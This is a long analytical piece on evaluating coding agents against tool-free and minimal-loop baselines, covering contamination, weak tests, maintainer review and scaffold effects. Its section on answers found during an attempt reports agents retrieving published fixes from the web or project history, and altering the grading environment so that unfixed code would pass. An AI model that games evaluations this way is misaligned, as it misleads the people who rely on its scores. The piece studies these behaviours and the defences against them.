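Faults in the benchmark, rather than limits in the agents' ability, caused many of the old failures. The researchers followed up 27 repaired instructions. Of these, 18 belonged to tasks that every system had failed before, and all the frontier systems now solve 15 of those tasks.

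The high scores also leave little room for an expensive system to score higher. Gemini 3.8 Flash in mini-SWE-agent fails only 33 tasks, so no other system can solve more than 33 that it doesn't. The Hard split, which is meant to help with this, contains 51 tasks that at least two of five model families had failed. Experts reviewed 54 candidates and removed three. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash solve the same number of the other 591 tasks, but Astra solves 46 of the Hard tasks and Gemini solves only 30.

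That is a large difference, but it comes from tasks chosen because models had failed them, so a buyer shouldn't expect a similar gap on ordinary work. Each Hard task is worth two percentage points. The engineers edited the instructions of 39 of the 51 tasks after selecting them, so some may have been selected because their original instructions were unclear.

### Answers remembered from training

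A system can know the answer to a task because the model learned it in training, which is contamination, or because the agent looked it up during the attempt. Using recent issues guards against contamination, but an agent may still find a published fix. Cutting off the internet prevents such lookups but doesn't address contamination.

OpenAI noticed contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 Verified tasks that its researchers considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't clearly ask for. The model's reasoning mentioned that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

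To check other models, the company used GPT-5 to probe GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task over 15 turns, adjusting its approach as it went. All three had memorized some of the answers. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the fix to Django's rule for valid usernames from little more than the task ID. Opus 4.5 reproduced the code that an Astropy fix had removed, including a comment word for word. GPT-5 had the reference patches and might have given hints, so a second model was used to check the strongest cases for leaks. The same method found fewer and milder cases in SWE-Bench Pro, where no model reproduced a whole patch verbatim. These probes show that the models had been exposed to some answers, but not how much this raised their scores.

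Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tried to measure that. They first showed each issue in Verified to a model piece by piece, without the code, while human experts looked for details in its responses that it could not have got from the prompt. Every model tested showed signs of recall on more than 65% of the tasks, and showed recall of the patch or tests themselves on more than 18%.

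They then disguised the repositories. They renamed files, functions and classes, reordered definitions, and rewrote the code near the bug without changing its behaviour. Four models running in mini-SWE-agent solved between 6.0 and 14.4 percentage points fewer tasks. (The largest drop came from a model that they tested only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of recall.)

Disguised code might be harder to work with. As a control, Chen and colleagues applied the same changes to 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini, and its pass rate stayed at 17.27%. That is reassuring but not conclusive, because the model solved only 19 of these tasks. A drop as steep as the one on Verified would have meant solving four or five fewer, a difference that random variation could easily hide.

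The disguises had a clearer effect on cost. With all of them applied, GPT-5.4-mini used 255% more input tokens on Verified, but only 22% more on the new tasks. In one Django task, an agent needed 217 actions instead of 37 to produce the same patch, because it could no longer go straight to the right file. A benchmark built on famous projects may therefore understate what an agent will cost on a company's private code.

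Memory may matter less for newer models. In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) estimated which fixes had been in a model's training data by testing whether the model could complete distinctive snippets from a repository, then checking whether the fix was still in that repository when the training data ended. When they excluded the tasks with those fixes, the ten leading entries lost more than 20% of their score on medium-difficulty tasks. The loss fell from 40% in 2023 to 5% in 2025. This is consistent with the evidence of widespread recall, because a strong model may remember a fix it could also have worked out.

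If the agent and the baseline use the same model, contamination helps both. It may help the baseline more, because a model that can't explore the repository gains more from already knowing what is in it. By contrast, only a system with tools can look up answers.

### Answers found during the attempt

*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, June 2026) reports a study by Cursor, a company that sells an AI code editor and trains its own coding model. An AI auditor read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-Bench Pro without being told which had passed. According to the auditor, the agent had retrieved the fix in 63% of the successful attempts. Usually the agent found the merged pull request or the corrected file on the public web. Less often, it found the fix in the project's history, which came with the container.

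The company then removed the history and blocked the internet, apart from package downloads. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. Cursor competes with other makers of coding agents, but the result is hard to dismiss as marketing because it reflects badly on Cursor's own model.

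A model that copies a fix may still be able to write one itself. While preparing V2, Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them, or about two-thirds. They also report results from SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a separate repair that revised 102 tasks, hid leftover test material and blocked code-hosting sites. With the leaks closed, 186 of one model's passes became failures, while only 15 failures became passes. Random variation would have produced a more even split. However, blocking websites can also cut off documentation, so some of the lost passes may not have relied on leaked material.

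Retrieved fixes can make extra spending look more productive than it is. Jain also tested models on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers other programming languages. With open access, raising Opus 4.8 from low to maximum reasoning effort increased its score from 79.5% to 91.2%. With restricted access, the score rose from 74.4% to 82.0%, a gain about a third smaller. Upgrading from Opus 4.6 to 4.8, both at maximum effort, seemed to add 14.8 points with open access but only 6.0 with restricted access. The model also tried to find the answer more often when the prompt told it to keep working without stopping.

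The distortion is greatest when the baseline has no tools. If such a model scored 60% on SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.8 would appear to lead by 27 points with open access and by 13 without it. About half of the 27-point lead would come from answers the baseline couldn't access. A buyer wouldn't get that half on private code, because nobody has published the fixes.

### Closed networks, clean containers and log review

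The most direct defence is to make the answers unreachable. In V2, the agent's container can connect only to the model during an attempt. Dan and colleagues also removed the fixes from the project history and turned off search tools that run outside the container. When they left the network open for comparison, Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 attempts and downloaded the task's own repository in 25. This rate is far below the one Cursor found for Opus 4.8, so evaluators can't assume one study's figure applies to another model or setup.

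A closed network doesn't protect the grading. The original version of Pro ran the hidden tests in the container that the agent had just used, so an agent could change its grade by altering the environment without fixing the code. V2 saves the agent's patch, applies it to a fresh copy of the task and runs the tests there. In a few attempts, agents couldn't download a library and fabricated a substitute outside the patch, so their work passed in their own containers but failed in the fresh copy.

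This check would not catch a fabricated component inside the patch, so someone still has to review the patches and logs. *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, explains how the company does this for two benchmarks. For FrontierCode, software scans the log of each attempt for known signs of cheating. Clear cases, such as opening the original pull request, score zero, and a language model reviews the less certain ones. For Terminal-Bench, an AI agent reads the full log of every attempt that passed.

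The company instructs this reviewer to "judge what the agent obtained, not where it connected." An agent may install packages, read documentation, or even search unsuccessfully for the solution, as long as it does the work itself. If it obtains the reference solution or the expected output, it scores zero, even if it rewrites the answer in its own words.

This policy leaves useful parts of the internet open, but it can understate an agent's ability. The V2 experiment suggests that a model could have solved many of the tasks whose answers it copied, but scoring those tasks zero counts them all as failures. Rerunning them with the answers blocked gives a better estimate. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that log review also can't compensate for tests that accept wrong behaviour.

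### Tests that accept wrong patches

A task from the plotting library Seaborn requires a curve-fitting function that can handle missing data in its two inputs, x and y. The original test covers only the case where both have missing values. One agent's patch passed that test but raised an error when only x had missing values.

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found this patch by having GPT-4o write additional tests. When a patch and the reference patch gave different results, two of the researchers decided whether the original tests were at fault. The team also fixed the software that reads the test results. In all, they found 345 wrong patches that had counted as passes in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench. Amazon's agent had led Verified with 55.0%, and another agent, devlo, had 54.2%. After the corrections, both had 53.6%.

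The corrections also affect Yang and colleagues' comparison of GPT-4 Turbo with and without an agent, which used Lite. The score fell from 2.67% to 2.33% without tools and from 18% to 17.33% in SWE-agent. The gap barely changed, from 15.3 points to 15.0, so the wrong patches that were caught account for little of the agent's advantage in this comparison. But the additional tests exposed weaknesses in only 23 of the 300 tasks, so more errors may have gone unnoticed.

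Some wrong patches are easy to catch with the test files that SWE-bench leaves out. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran each project's full set of tests on passing patches from three agents. On average, 7.8% of the patches failed, which lowered the agents' scores by 4.5 points.

Wang and colleagues then had a language model write tests to distinguish each patch from the reference patch, and 29.6% of the passing patches behaved differently. A patch that behaves differently isn't necessarily wrong. When they examined 77 of these patches, they judged 22 to be wrong and 4 to be correct, and couldn't decide about the other 51. From this they estimated that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong, which inflated the scores by about six points. The true figure could be considerably higher, depending on how many of the undecided patches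 were wrong.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) searched more aggressively for wrong verdicts and found more of them. It used a language model to write tests for lines of code that the existing tests never reached. The model also generated plausible but wrong patches, then wrote tests to reject them. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches from the top 30 agents on Verified that had passed the original tests, about one in five. The leading agent's score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it fell from first place to fifth.

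However, stricter tests can again lead to correct patches being rejected. In one of their examples, Django has to pass a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The reference patch converts the password to text. The new test rejects 25 patches that skip this step, because they fail if the password was entered as a number. A careful programmer might well call that a bug, but the request was only to change how Django passes the password, so the test could also count as an unstated requirement. Yu and colleagues had language models find and loosen tests that were too specific, which reduces this risk but leaves borderline cases to a model's judgement.

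Weak tests seem to raise agents' scores. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, sampled 49 Verified tasks and found that 28.5% had tests that would accept a patch known to be wrong. Across 134 submissions by frontier models, pass rates were about 14 percentage points higher on these tasks than on better-tested ones that humans had rated as equally difficult. The sample is small, and the two groups may differ in other ways, but a gap that size could change a ranking.

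### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, asked four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 AI-written patches for Verified tasks. Nearly all the patches had passed the hidden tests. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the maintainers didn't know whether a patch came from a person or an AI.

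Reviewers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave the maintainers 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68%. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have merged only about half of the AI patches that had passed the tests. On average, the models' adjusted scores were 24 points lower than their benchmark scores.

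The maintainers rejected some patches for poor style or ignoring the project's conventions, and others for breaking other code or failing to solve the problem. GPT-5 did noticeably worse on code quality than the Claude models. Valid patches seldom failed the tests. When maintainers looked at failed patches for 27 issues, they found a valid patch for only one of those issues.

These results don't show that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each had a single attempt, whereas a programmer would normally revise a patch after review. METR expects that better prompting would fix many of the problems. The reviewers also worked without the projects' usual automated checks. Models released since then may do better.

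The study didn't include patches from a model without tools, so it can't show whether an agent's passing patches are more or less acceptable to maintainers than the baseline's. If maintainers would reject half of each system's passing patches, the agent's lead in usable patches is half its lead on the benchmark, and each additional usable patch costs twice as much as each additional passing patch.

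## Choosing what to compare the agent with

How far an agent leads depends on its baseline, so a vendor could truthfully report any of several gaps. With GPT-4 Turbo on SWE-bench Lite, SWE-agent scored 15 points higher than the model answering once, but only 7 points higher than the model using a plain command line. *Agentless* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024) reports that, with GPT-4o, a fixed sequence of steps scored 14 points higher than SWE-agent at just over a quarter of the cost.

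### Six baselines, in rising order of help

| Baseline | What it adds | What a gain over the row above shows |
|---|---|---|
| Issue text alone | Only the user's report | (Starting point: what the model remembers or guesses) |
| Issue and files found by search | Some code, possibly the wrong code | Seeing code helps |
| Issue and the correct files | Certainty about which files to edit | Some failures came from missing or irrelevant code |
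| Fixed pipeline | Several candidate patches, and tests to choose between them | Testing and choosing beats one well-informed answer |
| Minimal loop | The model decides what to read, run and revise | Letting the model choose its own steps helps |
| Vendor's full product | Purpose-built tools, context management, perhaps subagents | The vendor's scaffold beats a simple one |

The order isn't strict. A pipeline or a loop has to find the correct files, so either could score lower than a setup in which someone supplies them.

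The invented sales-report bug shows what each step adds. Given only the issue, the model has to guess at the program's code. A keyword search might return the file that prints the report instead of the one that computes the average. Given the right file, the model would notice the division by zero, but it might return 0 where the yearly report needs `None`. A pipeline could request ten patches, run the project's tests on each and submit one that returns `None`. In a loop, the model reads the error message and corrects its patch. The pipeline and the loop reach the same fix, so an evaluator who compared the loop only with a single answer would credit the loop with an improvement that a fixed script can also achieve.

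Published comparisons often skip several intermediate baselines. *AgentForge* (2026) introduces a coding agent and compares it with one GPT-4o call that receives only the problem statement, so any gain includes the benefit of seeing the code. *SWE-Perf* (2025), a benchmark for speeding up existing code, is more informative because it reports results with the correct files supplied, with the Agentless pipeline, and with the OpenHands agent. It uses Claude 3.7 Sonnet for both the pipeline and the agent.

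### Finding the right code

The original SWE-bench results show how much depends on which files are in the prompt. In about 40% of the tasks, Jimenez and colleagues' keyword search with a limit of 27,000 tokens found every file that the reference patch edits, and in almost half it found none of them.

Raising the limit from 13,000 to 50,000 tokens increased the share of tasks with all the right files from 26% to 46%, but Claude 2's resolve rate fell from 1.96% to 1.22%. The extra code seems to have hurt the model's performance. Claude 2 resolved 4.8% of tasks when the researchers supplied the correct files, and 5.9% when they cut those files down to the edited lines and 15 lines on either side.

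They call the correct-files baseline less realistic, because an engineer may not know in advance which files need to change. It can also leave out code that the model needs in order to understand the edited files, but it is still useful for diagnosis. Claude 3 Opus resolved 3.79% of the full benchmark with searched files and 9.39% when shown only the code around the edits. Yang and colleagues report that the same model resolved 10.46% in SWE-agent. The prompts differed and the agent may have solved different tasks, but for that model, using an agent helped only slightly more than showing it the right code. A user would have needed to know roughly where the fix belonged to provide that code, so the agent's ability to find it was useful.

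A long prompt can remove the need to search the repository. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Jiang and colleagues resolved 50.8% of SWE-bench Verified by putting as much of the repository as possible into the prompt, compared with 47.8% for Agentless and 46.4% for OpenHands. Their method cost about $2.60 per task, while Agentless cost $0.25 and OpenHands $0.87. The model wrote eight patches per task, and software then chose one by running tests and taking a majority vote, so the method is partly a fixed pipeline. Without that selection, Gemini 1.5 Pro resolved 32% of a 100-task sample, compared with 38% of the whole benchmark with selection.

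### Agentless: tests without free tool use

Agentless has three stages, and the model never decides which stage comes next:

1. To locate the fault, the model reads a tree of file names and picks suspicious files, and an embedding search (which matches text by meaning) adds others. The model then sees only the headers of the classes and functions in those files, picks the relevant ones, reads their code and names the places to edit. It does this last step four times.
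2. To repair the fault, it writes ten patches for each of the four sets of locations, 40 in all.
3. To choose a patch, it writes tests that try to reproduce the bug. Software runs these and the project's existing tests on the patches, discards the worst and submits the most common of those that remain.

Xia and colleagues resolved 96 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite this way, or 32%, at $0.70 per task. SWE-agent, also using GPT-4o, resolved 18.33% at $2.53 per task. The best open-source agent in their comparison resolved 30.67%.

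The number of tasks the pipeline resolved depended heavily on how it selected a patch. A majority vote alone would have resolved 77 tasks. Adding the project's tests raised this to 81, and adding tests written by the model raised it to 96. At least one of the 40 patches was correct in 126 tasks, so in 30 tasks the pipeline had a correct patch but submitted an incorrect one. A single answer is therefore a poor measure of what a model can do without an agent loop.

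Because its sequence is fixed, Agentless also can't go back and revise its diagnosis if every patch fails the tests, as *PatchPilot* (2025) points out. Xia and colleagues found that closed-source agents did better than Agentless on issues that gave no clue to the location of the fault, where free exploration should help most. But many of those agents ran undisclosed models, so their advantage may have come from the models.

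Later comparisons with the same model don't settle whether a pipeline or an agent is better. In Jiang and colleagues' results, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 32.0% in Agentless, a pipeline, and 18.8% in OpenHands, an agent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 45.2% in Agentless, while OpenHands' developers reported 58.0% for it in their own agent. Jiang and colleagues had adapted Agentless to Gemini, which may explain some of the gap between Gemini's scores. Pipelines remained in use after agents had become common. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) used a modified Agentless to evaluate its models without requiring them to plan actions or use tools.

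### What SWE-agent's interface added

SWE-agent, which has commands designed for searching, viewing and editing files, scored 7 points higher than a plain command line. To find out which parts of the interface mattered, Yang and colleagues changed one part at a time and reran the 300 tasks with GPT-4 Turbo.

| Change to SWE-agent | Resolve rate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.0% |
| No worked example in the prompt | 16.3% |
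| No search commands | 15.7% |
| No syntax check on edits | 15.0% |
| Full history kept in the context | 15.0% |
| File viewer shows 30 lines instead of 100 | 14.3% |
| File viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| Search results shown one at a time | 12.0% |
| No edit command | 10.3% |

The agent did worse with a poor search tool than with none. When the tool showed one match at a time, the model tended to page through all of them until it ran out of money or context. Removing the edit command hurt performance the most, because the model then had to rewrite whole files or use awkward text-replacement commands. The smaller differences are less reliable, because two percentage points is only six tasks, and individual tasks often changed between pass and fail when the researchers repeated a run.

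These tools compensated for the weaknesses of a 2024 model. By November 2026, *RepoEviAgent* (2026) could use mini-SWE-agent, which has only a command line, as the common scaffold for five newer models. The paper gives the usual reason for choosing a minimal loop, that it reduces how much differences between scaffolds affect the results.

### Two models, two scaffolds

A product often introduces a new scaffold and a new model at the same time. To separate their effects, an evaluator can test two models in each of two scaffolds.

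In a hypothetical example with 100 tasks, a buyer's current agent, an older model in a minimal loop, solves 52. A vendor's product, which uses a newer model, solves 64. The buyer then also tests the newer model in the minimal loop and the older model in the vendor's product.

| | Minimal loop | Vendor's product |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 52 | 52 |
| Newer model | 64 | 64 |

The newer model solves 12 more tasks than the older one in either scaffold, and changing the scaffold adds nothing with either model. The agent's whole lead therefore comes from its newer model, and the buyer can get the same gain by switching models in the loop they already use.

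Some products don't support the older model. In that case, the run to do is the newer model in the minimal loop, because it shows how much of the product's 12-task lead comes from the model and how much from the scaffold. Here that run solved 64 tasks, compared with 52 for the older model in the same loop and 64 for the product, so the model accounts for all 12 tasks and the scaffold for none. If the run had solved only 55, the model would account for 3 of the 12 and the scaffold for 9.

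Real tables are seldom so tidy, because a scaffold can suit one model better than another. On SWE-bench Lite with searched files, Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 Turbo by 4.33% to 2.67%. In SWE-agent, which Yang and colleagues had developed with GPT-4 Turbo, it lost by 13% to 18%. Neither model was simply better, and the scaffold was worth 15 points to one and 9 to the other. (Larger grids work the same way. *Evaluating LLM-Based 0-to-1 Software Generation in End-to-End CLI Tool Scenarios* (2026) crosses seven models with two scaffolds.)

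Without scores for every combination of model and scaffold, readers can easily credit a gain to the wrong one. *Mind the Gap* (2026) tested models on an office-skills exam. GPT-5.5 scored 68.8% in Codex, 32.6 points more than in a single turn, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 53.0% in Claude Code, 16.4 points more. Their single-turn scores were therefore almost equal, at 36.2% and 36.6%. Codex may be the better scaffold, or GPT-5.5 may make better use of any scaffold. Only running each model in the other's scaffold could distinguish these explanations. *Mind the Gap* also warns that feedback, the chance to repair errors, the scaffold and the range of tools all changed at once.

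### What to hold equal

Apart from the part under test, both systems need the same conditions:

- The model version should be identical. *AgentForge* lists a published SWE-agent score for reference but notes that it comes from a different model configuration, so the gap can't be put down to the scaffold.
- Reasoning effort should match. In Cursor's tests, effort alone moved Claude Opus 4.8 by almost eight points even with the published fixes blocked.
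- Limits on time, tokens and steps should be the same and high enough that systems rarely reach them. *E2E-SWE* (2026) ran thirteen models in one simple loop with four hours, a million tokens of context and 1,000 turns per attempt. None reached the token or turn limit.
- Network access should be the same, since only a connected system can download a published fix.
- Both systems should attempt the same tasks. SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo scored 12.47% on the whole of SWE-bench and 18% on the Lite subset.
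- The grader should be the same version, with the same hidden tests and containers.

The information in the first prompt also belongs on this list, unless it is what the evaluator wants to test. The number of attempts matters too, but it is best treated as part of the cost. Setting equal limits doesn't ensure equal use of time and tokens, because a single answer can't use two hours or two million tokens.

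### Tools against no tools in 2026

*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) came close to isolating the value of running code. Its 17 tasks ask for Python functions that simulate how structures bend, vibrate or break. Each prompt fully describes the computation, so the model has no repository to search. Six recent models attempted every task five times in each of three setups: a single answer, a minimal loop called SimpleAgent, and OpenHands. The table counts the 102 model-task pairs by how the number of successes with each agent differed from the number with single answers.

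| Change from single answers | SimpleAgent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| From no successes to at least one | 10 | 9 |
| More successes than before | 31 | 22 |
| No change | 49 | 53 |
| Fewer successes, but at least one | 11 | 13 |
| From at least one success to none | 1 | 5 |

Most of the gains were in reliability on tasks the model could already solve some of the time. For tasks it solved only with the loop, the strength of the evidence varies. DeepSeek V4 Flash went from no successes in five attempts to five in five on one vibration task, which is hard to attribute to luck. Claude Opus 5 went from no successes to two on another task. A model that solves a task 30% of the time will fail five times in a row about one time in six, so Opus 5 might have been able to solve that task without the loop.

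The comparison between the two agent loops, OpenHands and SimpleAgent, is weaker. OpenHands had internet access and SimpleAgent didn't, and some OpenHands runs downloaded material from an earlier version of the benchmark. OpenHands also hit the token or time limit in 83 of its 510 attempts, compared with 9 for SimpleAgent. Kimi K3 solved one task in all five single answers but ran out of tokens in all five OpenHands attempts, so those failures are little evidence of whether it could write the code.

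A loop also helps only to the extent that its feedback is accurate, and here the models had to write their own tests. Hamdi and colleagues had language models review 249 attempts in which an agent finished and submitted wrong code. In 28.5% of those attempts, the agent's tests contained the same error as its program.

Tools made a much larger difference in *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* (Balepur, Tomlinson and Schnabel, 2026). The researchers generated small programs and asked for mechanical edits, such as deleting unused functions or passing a new parameter down a chain of calls. They then enlarged the tasks, for example by increasing the number of functions to edit from 5 up to 200. Models without tools received the code and had to write out the whole corrected program. Their accuracy fell as the tasks grew, while agents in GitHub Copilot's scaffold mostly stayed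 near-perfect.

The agents often wrote a short script to make the edits, so editing 200 functions took little more reasoning than editing five. Some tasks required knowing which branch of the code would run. An agent could run the code to find out, while a model without tools had to trace up to 200 steps of a loop in its reasoning. On most types of task with more than 100 steps or functions, GPT-5.4 Mini with tools outscored the stronger GPT-5.5 without them. A buyer might therefore do better to run a cheap model as an agent than to pay for a better model without tools.

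These tasks suit scripts unusually well. Balepur and colleagues asked agents to merge the shared logic of two classes while preserving small differences. A script helped little there, and the agents' accuracy fell as the code grew. Outside repository repair, *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (2026) found that hand-written single prompts matched a tool-using loop on average, but some benchmarks were impossible without real tools.

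### When removing the scaffold raises the score

*Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia et al., August 2026) reports a case in which a model did best with no scaffold. The study tested SWE-agent-LM, an open model that comes in two sizes and was trained on records of agents fixing issues, and Qwen2.5-Coder, the model it was built from. The table gives the share of 359 tasks that each solved.

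| Model | No scaffold | SWE-agent, 10 steps | SWE-agent, 75 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | 66.57% | 39.62% | 63.51% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 64.07% | 8.59% | Not run |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | 5.85% | 24.51% | Not run |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 52.92% | 0% | Not run |

The task makes this result less surprising. The model had to write one missing method in Django, typically four lines long, from its name, inputs and a description. Without a scaffold, it received the whole file with the method removed. In SWE-agent, it received only the file's path and had to use steps to open the file and make the edit, though there was almost nothing to search for.

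Most of the apparent harm came from the step limit. With 75 steps, SWE-agent-LM-32B scored almost as well as it did with a single answer. The remaining three-point gap amounts to 11 methods, and each setting was run only once. The experiment suggests that a loop adds little when the prompt already contains what the model needs. It doesn't show that an agent would do worse than a single answer on repository repair, where finding the code is part of the work. It also suggests that loops with tight step limits may be poor baselines. The simple loop in *AgentForge* had at most ten steps, which may have made the paper's own agent look better than it was.

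### Is the tool-free baseline unfair?

A vendor might object that its model learned to work with tools, so testing it without them handicaps it artificially. The results for SWE-agent-LM-7B support this objection. Its training cut its single-answer score from 52.92% to 5.85%. In 113 of the tasks that the original model had solved, the trained model wrapped its answer in formatting meant for an agent, and the grading software couldn't run it. Comparing the agent with this baseline would therefore mostly measure the effect of formatting.

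But the larger model kept its ability to answer directly, and current commercial models apparently have too. Anthropic trains Claude extensively with tools, and Claude Fable 5.1 still got 87.1% of its single answers right in Hamdi and colleagues' tests. A model can also be handicapped when it runs as an agent, as Qwen2.5-Coder's scores of 8.59% and 0% in SWE-agent show. An evaluator should read a sample of the baseline's failures and, if the code is sound but the format is wrong, fix the format and rerun the baseline.

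The baseline deserves as much tuning as the agent. Agentless scored 11% with Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 32% after Jiang and colleagues fixed how it parsed the model's replies. Their own long-prompt method fell from 32% to 9% on the 100-task sample when they removed the instruction to reason step by step. In either case, an evaluator who stopped at the lower score could have reported a lead for the agent of more than 20 points that came from neglecting the baseline.

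### Is a minimal loop already an agent?

A minimal loop lets the model choose its actions and respond to the results, so comparing a product with it measures only what the product's scaffold adds to a simpler one. In Yang and colleagues' results, that comparison would have left out more than half of SWE-agent's gain over a model given files found by search. In Hamdi and colleagues' results, OpenHands improved fewer tasks than SimpleAgent, so someone who tested only those two might conclude that agents are a waste of money, even though both often beat a single answer from the model.

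A minimal loop also suits some models better than others. *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026) found that mini-SWE-agent's success rate at setting up and running code-analysis tools averaged 37% but ranged from 9% to 63% depending on the model. Using the same minimal scaffold for every model removes one source of variation, but some models may depend more than others on the help it leaves out.

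### Which baseline for whom

A buyer should compare the product with whatever the team would otherwise use. If the team pastes code into a chat window, the comparison is a model given the correct files, plus the time a developer spends finding them. If the team can run its own tools, the comparison is a minimal loop, first with the product's own model and then with a cheaper one. If the product's model does equally well in the minimal loop, the scaffold is worth its price only if it adds enough convenience or security, or saves enough labour. Scores for a model given only the issue text don't help a buyer, because nobody would fix a bug that way.

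A researcher who wants to know whether interaction adds capability needs a stronger baseline than a buyer does. This baseline should be the same model without free tool use, but with the relevant code, a well-tuned prompt, several attempts and tests to choose between them. The researcher should then run the same model in a minimal loop, so that only the freedom to act changes. Tasks that the loop solves and the baseline doesn't are the best candidates for new capability, because the baseline already allows for better context and lucky attempts.

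## How much the scaffold matters when the model is fixed

Experiments that change only the scaffold mostly find small differences in resolve rate and much larger ones in the number of tokens used. But some models score ten or more points higher in their vendor's scaffold than with a plain command line.

### Three models, three scaffolds and 642 tasks

Dan and colleagues ran one of the largest of these experiments on SWE-Bench Pro V2, their repaired version of the benchmark. They tested three open-weight models in three scaffolds. mini-SWE-agent, the minimal loop, stops any command after 30 seconds. Pi and OpenCode have no such limit, and they add separate tools for reading, searching and editing files.

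| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Best minus worst, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% | 0.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% | 1.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% | 7.5 |

GLM-5.3 solved only six more tasks in its best scaffold, Pi, than in its worst, mini-SWE-agent. It solved 21 tasks in Pi that it didn't solve in mini-SWE-agent, and 15 the other way round, so most of the differences cancelled out. Inkling solved 66 tasks in OpenCode that it didn't solve in Pi, and only 18 the other way round, which is much harder to attribute to chance. The researchers found a technical fault that turned 13 attempts into failures, but none of those were Inkling's attempts in Pi, so the fault doesn't explain its lower score there.

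They also estimated how much of the variation in individual outcomes (solved or not) each factor explains. The task explained 31.7%, the model 2.65%, the scaffold 0.29%, and the particular pairing of model and scaffold 0.36%. The remaining 65.0% was unexplained.

The scaffold and the model each explain only a small share of the variation in outcomes, even though the models differed enough for any buyer to notice. Averaged over the three scaffolds, Kimi K3 solved 97.1% of the tasks and Inkling 88.5%, so Inkling failed about four times as often. The shares are small because each outcome is a single pass or fail, and even a much better model changes only a few outcomes in a hundred. Excluding the variation due to the task and the unexplained variation gives a more informative picture of what affects the average scores. The model explains about 80% of the rest, the scaffold 9%, and the pairing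 of model and scaffold 11%.

Dan and colleagues describe the leftover 65% as variation between runs. But they counted only one attempt per task for each pairing, so the 65% also includes any tendency of a model or scaffold to do well on particular tasks. Separating that tendency from luck requires repeated runs.

### Does a new scaffold change more than a second run?

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, tested seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on SWE-bench Verified, with the network closed. They ran many of the combinations again with nothing changed, and analysed the 45 longest tasks separately from 445 others.

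Rerunning the same system changed the outcome of a median of 13% of the long tasks. Swapping the scaffold also changed 13%, while swapping the model changed 26%.

They also checked whether each scaffold reliably wins its own set of tasks. For two Qwen models, they took the tasks that exactly one of a pair of scaffolds solved in each of the two runs. The same scaffold won both times in 5 cases and the winner switched in 7, which is about what chance would give. When they compared the two models instead, the same model won both times in 10 of 15 cases. A single-run list of tasks that "only this scaffold solves" may therefore be mostly due to luck.

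The larger set of tasks gives a tighter estimate. Averaged over four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from 0.9 points in mini-SWE-agent's favour to 1.2 in Claude Code's. This is good evidence that Claude Code has no large average advantage over a minimal loop on this kind of work. Estimates for individual models are less certain, and are typically consistent with a difference of up to five points.

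A single run can easily mislead. In one of their comparisons, which used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three scaffolds finished within 0.2 points of each other in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

Small trials are unlikely to settle whether one scaffold is better than another. Liu and Han calculate that a test on 45 tasks has only about a 50% chance of detecting a 13-point difference between scaffolds, while a test on 445 tasks has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5 points.

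### Vendors' products against neutral scaffolds

Models might do best in their own vendor's scaffold, since the vendor can tune it to them. In February 2026, METR tested this by measuring time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes about half the time. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a very simple loop. It ran GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, where one copy of the model gives advice before each action, others propose actions, and others rate the proposals.

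METR repeatedly drew random samples from its results to see how certain they were. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about what chance would produce. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so the evidence leans towards Triframe but isn't statistically significant. METR suspected that Claude Code might need more than the 8 million tokens allowed per attempt, but quadrupling the limit barely changed the estimate.

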